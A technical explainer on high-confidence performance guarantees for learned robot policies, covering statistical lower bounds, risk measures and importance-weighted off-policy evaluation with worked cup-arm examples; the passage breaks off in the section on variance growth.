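# High-confidence performance guarantees for learned robot policies

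## What the guarantee says

A high-confidence performance guarantee limits the probability that a learning algorithm will return a robot policy whose average performance is too low. The user sets the lowest acceptable average performance and the largest acceptable probability of falling below it. The designer builds the algorithm to stay within that probability. If the data are too few or too noisy, the algorithm returns no new policy and the robot keeps its current one.

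Most learning algorithms come with no such guarantee. They search for the behaviour that scores best on the available data, and the user finds out afterwards how well it works. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) argued that this is a major reason reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, is not used where a bad result would be costly or dangerous. The paper presented an algorithm with a guarantee and tested it on two small simulated problems and a digital marketing task. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to prediction and classification, and to limits on quantities other than average reward.

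In their survey *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2020, first circulated in 2019), Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris thought methods that give such guarantees were promising for robotics because they need no model of the robot's surroundings. But to their knowledge, nobody had used these methods on a real robotics problem, possibly because they need so much data. Hardware studies have followed. For example, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real-world tests with many simulated ones to compute confidence intervals for a policy's average real-world performance.

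### From one trial to average performance

A robot's *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps its observations to actions. For an arm that puts cups on a shelf, the observations are camera images and joint positions, and the actions are motor commands. A policy may be partly random, in which case it gives a probability for each possible action. A *trial* is one complete run, which starts when the arm reaches for a cup and ends when the cup is on the shelf or the floor, or when time runs out. A trial's *trajectory* is the ordered record of its observations, actions and rewards.

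The *return* is the total reward of one trial. Thomas and colleagues rescale it to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting the smallest possible total and dividing by the difference between the largest and smallest possible totals. For the cups, the simplest scheme gives 1 if the cup ends upright on the shelf and 0 otherwise. A finer scheme might subtract a little for slowness.

*Performance*, written ρ(π), is the expected return, the average over all the trials the policy might face, with their different cups, starting positions and slips. In the pass-or-fail version it is the policy's true success rate, which cannot be observed directly. Suppose the arm succeeds in 38 trials out of 50. The observed rate is 76%, but a policy with a somewhat lower true rate could get the same result by luck. For this count, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, gives a lower bound of 0.641 on the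 true rate at 95% confidence. The method has a random element, so the bound varies slightly between calculations. A user could claim a success rate of at least 0.6 at that confidence, but not 0.7, even though the arm beat 0.7 in the test. Evaluations in robot manipulation often stop at 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), and researchers often do not report whether their comparisons are statistically valid.

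Drawing a conclusion about the true average from 50 past trials requires an assumption about how the trials relate to each other. Usually, they are assumed to be *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each trial is drawn from the same distribution of situations and no trial affects another. The robot's future work must also come from that distribution. Thomas and colleagues state this last requirement as stationarity, meaning that the starting conditions and the mechanisms that produce observations, rewards and changes of state must stay the same over time. Where a real application departs from this, the guarantee holds only approximately. Robot trials can easily depart from the i.i.d. assumption. If one operator places every cup in nearly the same spot, 50 trials provide less information than 50 independent ones would. If a gripper pad wears smooth over an afternoon,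 the last trial no longer comes from the same distribution as the first. *Physical AI* mentions shared setups, operators and continuous operation as sources of correlation.

### The definition

Write D for the data set and a for the algorithm, so that a(D) is the output when the user runs the algorithm on D. The output is either a policy or the message "no solution found". The user picks a threshold, ρ−, and an error probability, δ. The algorithm has the guarantee if

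Pr( a(D) is a policy and ρ(a(D)) < ρ− ) ≤ δ.

Suppose the user of the cup arm asks for a success rate of at least 0.9 and sets δ at 0.05. The only random thing inside the brackets is the data set D, which here includes any random numbers the algorithm uses. Chance decided which cups came up in the trials and which ones slipped, so another week's trials would have produced a different data set and perhaps a different policy. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues explain that if the algorithm were run on each of a large number of complete data sets, we should expect at most roughly 100δ% of the results to be bad. If 1,000 workshops with identical arms each collected their own data, on average no more than 50 of them would end up with a policy whose true success rate is below 0.9.

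The 5% limits the chance that the algorithm returns a policy whose true success rate is below 0.9, not the chance that the arm drops the next cup. A policy with a true success rate of exactly 0.9 meets the threshold and still fails one trial in ten. The definition also doesn't limit how bad the policies in the unlucky workshops are, so they might succeed 89% of the time, or 20%. Before any data exist, the most one can say about the next trial is that the probability that the algorithm returns a policy which then fails its first trial is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5%.

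The 5% is a share of all 1,000 workshops, including those where the algorithm found no solution. Suppose the task is so hard that hardly any policy in the search reaches 0.9. Then 960 workshops might get "no solution found" while the other 40 get policies that all fall below the threshold. The guarantee still holds, because the error rate is 4%. It is therefore a mistake to read 95% confidence in the algorithm as a 95% chance that a returned policy meets the threshold. Estimating that chance would also require some idea of how often the search finds good policies.

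The guarantee applies to the algorithm because any particular policy a workshop holds has a fixed true success rate. As Thomas and colleagues point out, the probability that this rate reaches 0.9 is either 1 or 0, so a rule requiring "at least 95% probability that this policy is good" would mean the designer must already know which policies are good. They also reject the alternative of letting the algorithm return any policy that looks safe given the data. When many policies are examined, some bad ones will look good by luck, and the chance of returning one of them can grow to δ times the number of policies. Algorithms with the guarantee usually avoid this by choosing a single candidate and testing its safety on data not used in the search. In their 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues do call a policy safe, but they add that this describes a belief about the policy given the data, not the policy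 itself.

An algorithm with an *exact guarantee* keeps the error rate under δ at every finite sample size, with no assumptions beyond the ones above. An algorithm with an *approximate guarantee* also makes a simplifying assumption, such as that the average of many returns is normally distributed. It needs less data, but its true error rate may exceed δ. The 2015 paper calls such algorithms "semi-safe", and the 2019 paper calls them "quasi-Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

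### An algorithm that never returns anything

An algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs "no solution found" satisfies the definition for every ρ− and every δ, because it never returns a policy and so can't return one below the threshold. Since this algorithm is useless, a user has to judge usefulness by some other standard.

Thomas and colleagues build this into the designer's task, which is to find the algorithm that scores highest on some measure of usefulness among those that satisfy the probability constraint. Finding the best one is generally intractable, so in practice the algorithm must satisfy the constraint and the designer makes it as useful as they can. Their experiments report usefulness and constraint violations separately. In one, they trained classifiers to predict whether students' grade averages would exceed 3.0, under limits on unfair treatment by gender. For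 growing amounts of data, they plotted the classifiers' accuracy, how often each algorithm returned a solution, and how often that solution broke the fairness limit. The standard algorithms always returned a solution, while those with a guarantee did so only when they had enough data. Only the algorithms with a guarantee reliably enforced all five fairness definitions tested.

For the cup arm, the corresponding quantity is *power*, the probability that a policy that truly meets the threshold passes the test. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time and the user requires 90%. An algorithm that returns this policy in two data sets out of three is more useful than one that returns it in one out of ten, though both may have the same guarantee. Power depends heavily on the number of trials.

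### Other things that go by the name of safety

Both papers present their guarantees as a form of safety, a word roboticists also use for several other things. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines its field to include both reasonable performance and respect for safety constraints, during learning, deployment, or both. Niekum, in *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, proposed the formula "Safety = Correctness + Confidence", where correctness means meeting or exceeding a measure of performance and confidence means a guarantee of correctness, which may be probabilistic. For the cup arm, correctness is a success rate of at least 0.9, and the confidence is 95%.

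The formula is useful mainly because it lets users set the required performance and the confidence level separately. It does not specify the performance measure, and a poor choice of measure produces a high-confidence guarantee about the wrong quantity.

Formal verification relies on a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave. An engineer writes this model and a logical specification, such as that the arm never swings a cup over a person's hands, then proves that the policy cannot violate the specification or computes a bound on the probability that it will. Kroemer and colleagues class this as an exact method, in contrast to probabilistic bounds on expected return. The proof is only as good as the model, and manipulation is hard to model because small changes in an object's position or the timing of a contact can greatly change the outcome. A statistical guarantee uses trials of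 the policy instead of a model.

Safe exploration concerns what happens while the robot is learning. A guarantee on the returned policy does not cover damage during data collection, such as cups that the arm breaks. Whether this matters depends on the task. In examples from Kroemer and colleagues, a robot learning to handle a fragile object needs safeguards during learning, while a legged robot that can practise its gait in a support rig needs a guarantee only for the final result.

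Worst-case robustness is a guarantee for every circumstance within a specified set. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe robust control as finding one controller that stays stable under every disturbance within bounds the designer fixes in advance. For the cup arm, this might mean any cup between 100 and 600 grams. Such a guarantee involves no δ and no average over typical cups, and it does not cover a 700-gram cup.

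The same review sorts safety constraints into three levels. Hard constraints always hold, probabilistic constraints hold with a stated probability, and soft constraints only give the robot an incentive to comply. Brunke and colleagues place limits on an expected total in the lowest level, along with penalty terms. ρ(π) is an expected total, so even a very high-confidence guarantee covers only an average and does not limit how badly a single trial can go.

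### Two policies with the same average

Suppose the arm now carries a heavier load, a full crate of cups that could injure somebody if it fell. A quick, clean placement has a return of 1, a slow one slightly less, and a dropped crate 0. One policy moves steadily and scores 0.98 in every trial. Another moves hastily, scores 1 in 98% of trials and drops the crate in the other 2%. Both have a performance of 0.98, which is their average return. With a threshold of 0.95, the algorithm may output either policy and still meet its guarantee. More data would only make the user more certain of the average, which is the same for both.

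Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger in a self-driving car would be happy to hear that its average behaviour is not to crash. They compare several ways of summarising a distribution of outcomes as one number. They define these measures for costs, so for returns the sign flips and low values are bad. *Value-at-risk* at the 5% level is the highest return that the policy falls short of in no more than 5% of trials. *Conditional value-at-risk* at the same level is the average return over the worst 5% of trials. The values for the two crate policies are as follows.

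| Measure | Steady policy | Hasty policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Value-at-risk, 5% level | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, 5% level | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Worst case | 0.98 | 0 |

The hasty policy has the higher value-at-risk at the 5% level. It drops the crate in only 2% of trials, too few to affect that figure, though at the 1% level its value-at-risk would fall to 0. Conditional value-at-risk does reflect the drops, because it averages the worst 5% of trials. These are the 2% with a dropped crate and another 3% that went perfectly, so the average is 0.03/0.05, or 0.6.

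Value-at-risk can also make a group of robots look riskier than the sum of its members' risks. If three arms run the hasty policy independently, each has a 2% chance of dropping its crate, so at the 5% level the value-at-risk for each arm is zero drops. But the chance that at least one of the three crates falls is 1 − 0.98³, about 5.9%, so the value-at-risk for the group is one drop. Majumdar and Pavone argue that a sensible measure should never rate a group as riskier than the sum of its separate risks. Conditional value-at-risk satisfies this axiom and the others they propose. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking regulation, replaced value-at-risk with conditional value-at-risk for market risk in 2014. The worst case also satisfies the axioms, but it can be too cautious to be useful, since a car that had to rule out every crash could never drive.

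The right target depends on how serious a single bad trial would be. Kroemer and colleagues recommend expected return where long-run results matter more than any one attempt, as with the percentage of correctly manufactured items, and risk-aware measures where one trial could cause damage or injury. Expected return therefore suits the plastic cups, and a risk-aware measure suits the crate. A limit on the probability of failure is enough where all failures are equally bad, but it doesn't account for severity, so a robot whose accidents range from a scratch to a broken wrist needs something like conditional value-at-risk.

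Changing the measure does not help with the confidence half of Niekum's formula. Thomas and colleagues note that standard risk-sensitive methods typically give no practical guarantee about the solutions they return. The hasty policy has a 36% chance of dropping no crates in 50 trials, and a user who computed its conditional value-at-risk from a run without drops would get a perfect score.

For the crate, it is simpler to keep the definition and change the return. Score a trial 1 if the crate stays in the gripper and 0 if it falls, whatever the speed. Performance is then the probability of not dropping the crate, which is 1 for the steady policy and 0.98 for the hasty one, so a threshold of 0.999 separates them. Thomas and colleagues allow for constraints of this form, and give the example of a tumour classifier that must miss a malignant tumour with probability at most 0.1%. The user can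 then maximise speed among the policies that pass. The alternative is to keep one return and make a drop count for much more in it. This leads to what Majumdar and Pavone call "cost function hacking", because the user has to guess a penalty large enough to matter and may get irrational behaviour from a careless one. A limit on the drop rate is easier to state and defend, but establishing one as strict as one in a thousand takes far more than 50 trials.

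## Lower confidence bounds from a policy's own trials

The simplest case is a policy that stays fixed while the robot runs it n times. Suppose the cup arm succeeds in 92 of 100 attempts, an observed success rate of 0.92. The user wants to know how high a true rate the data can support. A *lower confidence bound* is a number, calculated from the returns, that lies at or below the true performance ρ(π) with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is again 0.05.

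These bounds need no model of the arm or of the policy's inner workings. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) treats the result of each trial as a single random number generated by the robot or its simulator. The bound depends only on these returns, the number of trials and δ. Methods differ in what they assume about the distribution of returns, and for 92 successes in 100 trials their lower bounds on the success rate range from 0.76 to 0.875. The user must choose the policy before the trials begin, because picking the best of several after testing them requires a correction.

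### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 bound assumes only that the returns X₁, …, Xₙ are independent, have the same mean and lie between 0 and 1. If X̄ is their average, the lower bound X̄ − t is wrong when X̄ exceeds the true performance by more than t, so t must be large enough to make this unlikely.

The derivation starts from Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and has average A, it reaches c with probability at most A/c. (At most one person in twenty can own twenty times the average wealth.) For any positive number λ, the average overshoots by at least t exactly when exp(λ Σ(Xᵢ − ρ)) reaches exp(λnt), so Markov's inequality gives

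Pr( X̄ − ρ ≥ t ) ≤ E[ exp(λ Σ(Xᵢ − ρ)) ] / exp(λnt).

Because the trials are independent, the expectation splits into a product of n factors, one per trial. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) for every distribution between 0 and 1. The 8 comes from the largest variance such a return can have, which is 1/4 and belongs to a policy that scores 1 half the time and 0 the other half. So

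Pr( X̄ − ρ ≥ t ) ≤ exp( nλ²/8 − λnt ).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π) ≥ X̄ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For 100 trials and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.122, so the bound for the cup arm is 0.798. The guarantee is exact, but the margin does not depend on how much the returns vary. The bound would still be 0.798 if all 100 trials had scored exactly 0.92.

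### Using the spread and shape of the returns

Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil's *empirical Bernstein* bound of 2009 replaces the worst-case variance with the variance of the sample, s². For returns between 0 and 1, the form in Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, comes to

ρ(π) ≥ X̄ − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The square-root term is a margin for the spread of the returns. The last term is needed because the true variance is unknown. The 2 in ln(2/δ) appears because the method assigns half of the error probability to the variance and half to the mean. The guarantee is again exact, under the same assumptions as Hoeffding's.

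For 92 successes in 100 trials, the sample variance is 0.074, less than a third of the worst case. The spread margin is therefore only 0.074, but the last term adds 0.087, and the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.759, below Hoeffding's. With 9,200 successes in 10,000 trials, the empirical Bernstein bound is the higher of the two. Its margins are 0.007 and 0.001, which give a bound of 0.912, while Hoeffding's margin of 0.012 gives 0.908. The order reverses because the last term shrinks as 1/n and the other margins only as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many trials divides the last term by about a hundred and the others by ten.

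At this success rate, the empirical Bernstein bound becomes tighter than Hoeffding's after a little over 300 trials. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, it never does, because the variance is close to the worst case and the empirical Bernstein bound has a larger logarithm. With graded returns that vary little, it becomes tighter much earlier. If every trial scored 0.92, it would subtract 0.087 from the mean after 100 trials, while Hoeffding's would subtract 0.122.

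The difference matters more when the user's assumed limits on the returns are loose. If returns can lie anywhere between a and b, Hoeffding's whole margin is proportional to b − a, whereas only the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound is. As Thomas and colleagues point out, Hoeffding's inequality divides this range by √n, and the empirical Bernstein bound divides it by n. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran simulated navigation policies for 10,000 episodes under each of several noise settings and applied Hoeffding's inequality to the rewards. One policy averaged a reward of about 26, but its lower bound was −273.5. That margin of about 300 corresponds to a reward range of 20,000. With the same range, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound would have been about 24, and the full margin would also have included a term for the spread of the rewards. A user who can find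 a tighter limit on the possible returns before collecting data gets a better bound without running more trials.

T. W. Anderson's 1969 bound uses the whole sample. It starts from a curve that gives, for every value x, the share of trials that returned x or less. With probability at least 1 − δ, this curve is nowhere more than ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) below the true curve (for δ up to 0.5). Anderson's lower bound is the smallest mean that any curve within this margin could have. Moving a share ε of the probability from the best observed returns to 0, the worst possible return, and then taking the average gives this bound. It depends on the largest return observed rather than the largest return possible, which helps when the theoretical maximum is huge.

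Anderson's bound is never looser than Hoeffding's for δ up to 0.5. It is usually tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound, unless the variance is very small compared with the range and there are many trials. It needs the trials to be identically distributed as well as independent. For pass-or-fail returns, this version of the bound equals Hoeffding's, because moving 12.2% of the probability from 1 to 0 lowers the average by 0.122.

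### Counting successes

Pass-or-fail data allow a much better bound, because the number of successes follows a binomial distribution and the true success rate is the only unknown. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson used this fact in 1934. For each possible true rate, their method computes the probability of seeing at least as many successes as the robot achieved, and rules the rate out if that probability is below δ. The lower bound is the lowest rate not ruled out.

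A cup arm with a true rate of 0.86 would reach 92 or more successes in 4.9% of 100-trial experiments, just under the allowed 5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound is therefore 0.860. If the true rate were 0.80, close to Hoeffding's bound, that probability would be less than one in a thousand. Hoeffding's bound is well below what the data justify because the same formula must hold for every distribution between 0 and 1.

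The Clopper–Pearson guarantee is exact for independent trials with the same success rate. Its true error rate is usually somewhat below δ because successes come in whole numbers, so the bound moves in jumps. Vincent and colleagues state that no method without a random element can improve on the bound. Many popular intervals for a success rate, including the Wald, Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals, do not guarantee the stated confidence. GS and colleagues rejected the Wald interval, which assumes a normal distribution, because it covers the true rate too rarely when that rate is near 0 or 1. A good robot policy has a success rate near 1. They also counted failures, meaning episodes that missed the goal or broke a safety limit, for the policy with the useless reward bound of −273.5. That policy failed in 10.9% of its episodes, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its true failure rate was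 11.6%.

### Student's t and the bootstrap

The t interval, which W. S. Gosset published in 1908 under the name Student, assumes that the average of the returns is normally distributed. The bound is X̄ − t·s/√n, where t is a percentile of Student's distribution, about 1.66 for 100 trials at 95% confidence. For the cup arm, the margin is 0.045 and the bound is 0.875. The central limit theorem supports the assumption for large n, but the guarantee is approximate because the average is never exactly normal at finite n unless the returns themselves are normal.

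The *bootstrap* uses the sample in place of the true distribution, rather than relying on a normal distribution. The user draws n returns with replacement from the n observed ones, records their average, and repeats this 2,000 times. A simple version of the method takes the 5th percentile of these averages as the lower bound. The *bias-corrected and accelerated* version, BCa, adjusts that percentile based on how many of the resampled averages fall below the observed one and how skewed the data are. It measures this skew by leaving out each return in turn and recomputing the average. This guarantee is approximate too, because a sample may not contain the rare returns that matter most.

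The table gives the bounds for a 92% observed success rate at δ = 0.05. In the table, "independent" also means that all trials have the same mean.

| Method | Assumptions | Guarantee | 100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Independent, returns in [0, 1] | Exact | 0.798 | 0.908 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Independent, returns in [0, 1] | Exact | 0.759 | 0.912 |
| Anderson | i.i.d., returns never below 0 | Exact | 0.798 | 0.908 |
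| Clopper–Pearson | i.i.d., pass or fail | Exact | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| Student's t | i.i.d., normally distributed average | Approximate | 0.875 | 0.916 |

### Exact or approximate

In the 2015 paper that introduced their policy-improvement algorithm, Thomas and colleagues compared three methods on a gamma distribution, which never goes below zero and has a long upper tail. For each sample size from 20 to 2,000, they drew 100,000 samples, computed a 95% lower bound on the mean from each, and counted an error whenever the bound was above the true mean. The exact method, a variant of the empirical Bernstein bound that cuts off very large values and was designed for data from a different policy, made no errors. The t interval's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed at around 5% throughout.

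An exact method that never errs when the user allows a 5% error rate is wasting data. Its bounds are lower than they need to be, so it will reject policies that should pass. Thomas and colleagues point out that the exact guarantee already depends on the robot's environment not changing over time. They argue that if this assumption is badly wrong, assuming a normally distributed average may be a minor fault in comparison. They also note that medical researchers routinely use BCa in analyses where mistakes can have serious consequences.

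The simulation favors the approximate methods, though, because its distribution has a long upper tail. A typical small sample from such a distribution misses the rare large values, so its average is too low and a lower bound errs on the safe side. The returns of a good robot policy usually have a long lower tail instead, with many near-perfect trials and an occasional disaster. A small sample then tends to miss the disasters, so its average is too high.

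Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) tested this direction in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*. They worked with upper bounds on the mean loss, which become lower bounds on the mean return if loss is defined as 1 minus return. For small samples, the t interval's error rate exceeded 5% on losses that were mostly small with a few larger ones, and even on losses spread evenly between 0 and 1. By a common rule of thumb, 30 observations are enough for the t interval, but they give a log-normal example in which the distribution of the sample mean is still visibly skewed at 80.

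The cup and crate examples show how large the errors can be. If the cup arm's true success rate is 0.874, it will succeed at least 92 times out of 100 in about 10% of experiments, and each time the t bound will be above the true rate. The t bound is 0.015 higher than Clopper–Pearson's, but its error rate is twice the permitted one. The failure is worse for the hasty policy, which gets through 50 trials without a drop 36% of the time. The sample variance is then zero, so the t interval gives a lower bound of exactly 1, which would mean the policy never drops anything. The bootstrap gives the same bound, since every resample of 50 successes is another 50 successes. Clopper–Pearson gives 0.942, which is below the true rate of 0.98.

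For success counts, there is little reason to accept an approximate guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is only 0.015 below an approximate one at 100 trials, and the difference almost disappears at 10,000. The choice is harder for graded returns, where Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds can be very loose. With several hundred trials, including a fair number of bad ones, the t interval or BCa is a reasonable compromise if the user reports the guarantee as approximate. With few trials or hardly any bad ones, neither method is reliable because the data contain too little of the lower tail.

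### Tighter exact bounds

Two recent approaches narrow the gap for graded returns. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build a bound from a series of imaginary bets. To test whether the true mean could be some value m, a statistician starts with one unit of money and bets on each trial before seeing its result. The odds are fair if the mean is m, so the statistician's money would then stay the same on average. If it grows large anyway, m is probably wrong.

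Suppose m = 0.8 for the cup arm. The statistician starts with one unit of money and places bets that multiply it by 1.15 after each success and by 0.4 after each failure. These bets are fair at a success rate of 0.8, since 0.8 × 1.15 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1. After 92 successes and 8 failures, the one unit has grown to about 250. By Markov's inequality, the chance of ending a fair game with 20 units or more is at most 1/20. At δ = 0.05, the statistician therefore excludes any m for which the money reaches 1/δ = 20, including 0.8. For m = 0.85, fair bets that multiply the money by 1.075 after a success and 0.575 after a failure turn one unit into about 9, so 0.85 remains possible. The statistician plays such a game for every m at once, and the lower bound is the smallest m that is not excluded.

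Hoeffding's inequality corresponds to an inefficient way of betting. Its payoff, exp(λ(Xᵢ − m) − λ²/8), has an average that is usually below 1 even when the mean is m, so the statistician's wealth grows more slowly than it would with a fair payoff. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use payoffs that average exactly 1 when the mean is m, and they let the size of each bet depend on earlier results so that the bets adjust to the variance of the returns. The guarantee stays exact as long as each bet is set before its trial. In their simulations, the betting intervals were much narrower than those from Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein methods. On data that clustered around 0.25, for example, the betting intervals adapted to both the low variance and the asymmetry.

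The method also works for trials that are not i.i.d., provided that the expected return of each trial, given all the earlier ones, equals the same μ. The spread of the returns may change as the robot warms up, as long as the average does not. The limit of 1/δ also holds at every point in the game, so a user may check the results after each trial. Sequential tests use this property.

The bound of Phan and colleagues is designed for small samples and requires i.i.d. trials. Each result is again a loss, 1 minus the return, and the goal is an upper bound on the mean loss. Anderson's method uses a fixed margin around the curve of observed results. Phan and colleagues instead simulate how the true curve might pass through the data.

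1. Choose a score that ranks possible data sets, such as their average loss.
2. Draw n random numbers between 0 and 1 and sort them. They stand for the heights of the true curve at the n observed losses. For a continuous distribution, those heights behave like such random numbers whatever its shape.
3. Among all data sets that score no higher than the observed one, find the largest mean loss that is consistent with these heights.
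4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and take the 95th percentile of the results.

Phan and colleagues prove that the bound holds for any sample size and any choice of score, apart from a small simulation error, for which they give a correction. If the score is Anderson's bound, the new bound is never looser than Anderson's or, for δ up to 0.5, Hoeffding's. If the score is the average and the results are pass or fail, the new bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound. A score based on the squares of the losses gave substantially tighter bounds in their simulations, but they do not prove that it always does. For 50 trials, 10,000 repetitions took a few seconds, which is negligible compared with the time a robot needs to run the trials.

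### Bounds on the bad trials

A bound on average performance does not distinguish the steady crate policy from the hasty one, so Vincent and colleagues also bound value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and the probability of failure, in addition to the mean. Their results are upper bounds on cost, and the versions here are the equivalent lower bounds on return.

A lower bound on the value-at-risk can be read from a sorted list of returns. At the 5% level, about five of 100 returns should fall at or below the value-at-risk, and the chance that fewer than two do is 3.7%. The second-worst of 100 returns is therefore a lower bound with at least 96% confidence. For other sample sizes, the binomial distribution determines which position in the list to use. With fewer than 59 trials, even the worst return is not low enough for 95% confidence. The method assumes i.i.d. trials but doesn't require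 a limit on how bad a return can be. Statisticians have known it since the 1940s, but Vincent and colleagues found that many recent papers use looser bounds.

Conditional value-at-risk is much harder to bound, because it averages the worst trials and a rare disaster can change that average a lot. The user must therefore know the worst possible return. Like Anderson's, the bound assigns a share ε of all trials to the worst possible return. It then fills the rest of the tail with the worst returns observed and averages the tail. At the 5% level, the bound equals the worst possible return until ε falls below 0.05, which takes 600 trials when δ is 0.05. Even after 2,400 perfect trials, ε is 0.025, so half of the tail is still assigned the worst possible return and the bound is only 0.5.

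The Clopper–Pearson bound also applies to the probability of failure. After the same 2,400 perfect trials, it puts the failure rate below about 0.13%. This is a practical reason to prefer a limit on the drop rate, since the trials constrain how often drops happen much more tightly than they constrain the average of a tail whose worst cases nobody has seen.

Vincent and colleagues checked the four bounds in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on a two-legged runner called Half Cheetah, a four-legged Ant and a Swimmer. The policies were fixed sequences of motor commands, and only the starting position was random. For each bound, they estimated the true value from 10,000 runs, then computed the bound 1,000 times, each time from a fresh batch of 100 runs. They set δ at 0.2 and looked at the worst 30% of outcomes. Each bound held in at least 80% of the batches. The bounds on value-at-risk and failure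 probability were close to the true values, while those on the mean and conditional value-at-risk were somewhat loose. At these settings ε is 0.09, so the conditional value-at-risk bound treats almost a third of the tail as worst-case outcomes.

They also turned the failure bound into a test. The Ant had to keep its body within a set height range in at least 70% of runs, and a policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 30%. With 10 runs and δ at 0.2, a policy could fail no more than once and still pass. They applied the test 1,000 times to each of 20 randomly generated policies. Policies whose true failure rate was above 30% passed less than 20% of the time, as the guarantee requires. In another experiment, a simulated robot hand had 20 candidate plans for turning over an egg. The bound for the plan that looked best was wrong too often until they corrected for having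 picked it from the 20.

These experiments confirm the bounds for the simulator that produced the runs. For the guarantee to cover a physical robot, the simulator must reproduce the real distribution of outcomes, or the user must run the trials on the robot itself. The calculations are the same in both cases, but hardware trials are slow, and 600 is a large number to run before a conditional value-at-risk bound becomes informative.

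## Bounds from data collected by a different policy

All the bounds so far require the robot to run the policy many times, which takes staff time and wears out hardware. A bad policy can also be dangerous to run. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, give the example of a factory robot whose poor new policy could slow production, damage the robot or hurt people nearby. Such a factory often has records from thousands of trials of its current policy. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records from one policy, the *behaviour policy*, to estimate the performance of another, the *evaluation policy*. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues turned such an estimate into a lower confidence bound, which lets a user judge a policy before its first trial.

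Their bound is exact and needs no model of the robot, but the data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of decisions in a trial. Later methods need less data because they add a learned model, but most lose the exact guarantee.

### Reweighting old trials

Suppose the cup arm places 95% of cups successfully when it grips the handle and 85% when it grips the rim. The behaviour policy uses each grip half the time, so its performance is 0.90. The evaluation policy would use the handle 60% of the time. Its trials would contain 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as many handle grips as the records do, and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as many rim grips. The user therefore multiplies the return of each handle trial by 1.2 and of each rim trial by 0.8. The expected weighted return is 0.5 × 0.95 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.91, which equals the performance of the evaluation policy.

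The factors 1.2 and 0.8 are *importance weights*. For a longer trial, write s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on for the situations and actions in its trajectory τ. The probability of the whole trajectory under a policy π is

Pr(τ | π) = Pr(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · Pr(s₂|s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · …

The factors for the starting situation and for the way the world responds are the same under both policies. When the user divides the probability under the evaluation policy πₑ by the probability under the behaviour policy π_b, they cancel, which leaves

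w(τ) = [πₑ(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁)] · [πₑ(a₂|s₂)/π_b(a₂|s₂)] · …

The user needs to know how likely each policy was to choose each recorded action, but not how cups slide or grippers slip. The *importance-weighted return* is w(τ) times the return R(τ). Its average over trials of the behaviour policy is

Σ Pr(τ | π_b) · [Pr(τ | πₑ) / Pr(τ | π_b)] · R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | πₑ) · R(τ) = ρ(πₑ),

so the estimate is unbiased.

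This sum includes only trajectories that the behaviour policy could have produced. If the behaviour policy always used the handle, every weight would be 0.6/1, and the average would be 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 instead of 0.91. Since returns are never negative, leaving out the rim trials can only lower the total. Thomas and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so a lower bound on the average weighted return is still a lower bound on performance.

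The same gap is dangerous if a user reweights failures instead of successes. The weighted failure rate would be 0.6 × 0.05 = 3%, but the evaluation policy would fail 9% of the time. When the records lack some of the evaluation policy's actions, reweighting can therefore support a lower bound on success but not an upper bound on failure.

### How the variance grows

Take a robot that chooses between two actions at every step. The behaviour policy picks each with probability 0.5, and the evaluation policy picks them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The weight for one step is 1.2 or 0.8, with an average of 1 and an average square, or second moment, of

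0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04.

Over a whole trial, the average weight is still 1, but the second moment multiplies by 1.04 at each step, reaching about 50 after 100 steps and about 3 × 10⁸ after 500. Most of the total weight comes from rare trials. A trial with equal numbers of both actions has a weight of 0.13 after 100 steps and 0.00004 after 500, whereas a trial that takes the favoured action at all 100 steps has a weight of about 83 million.

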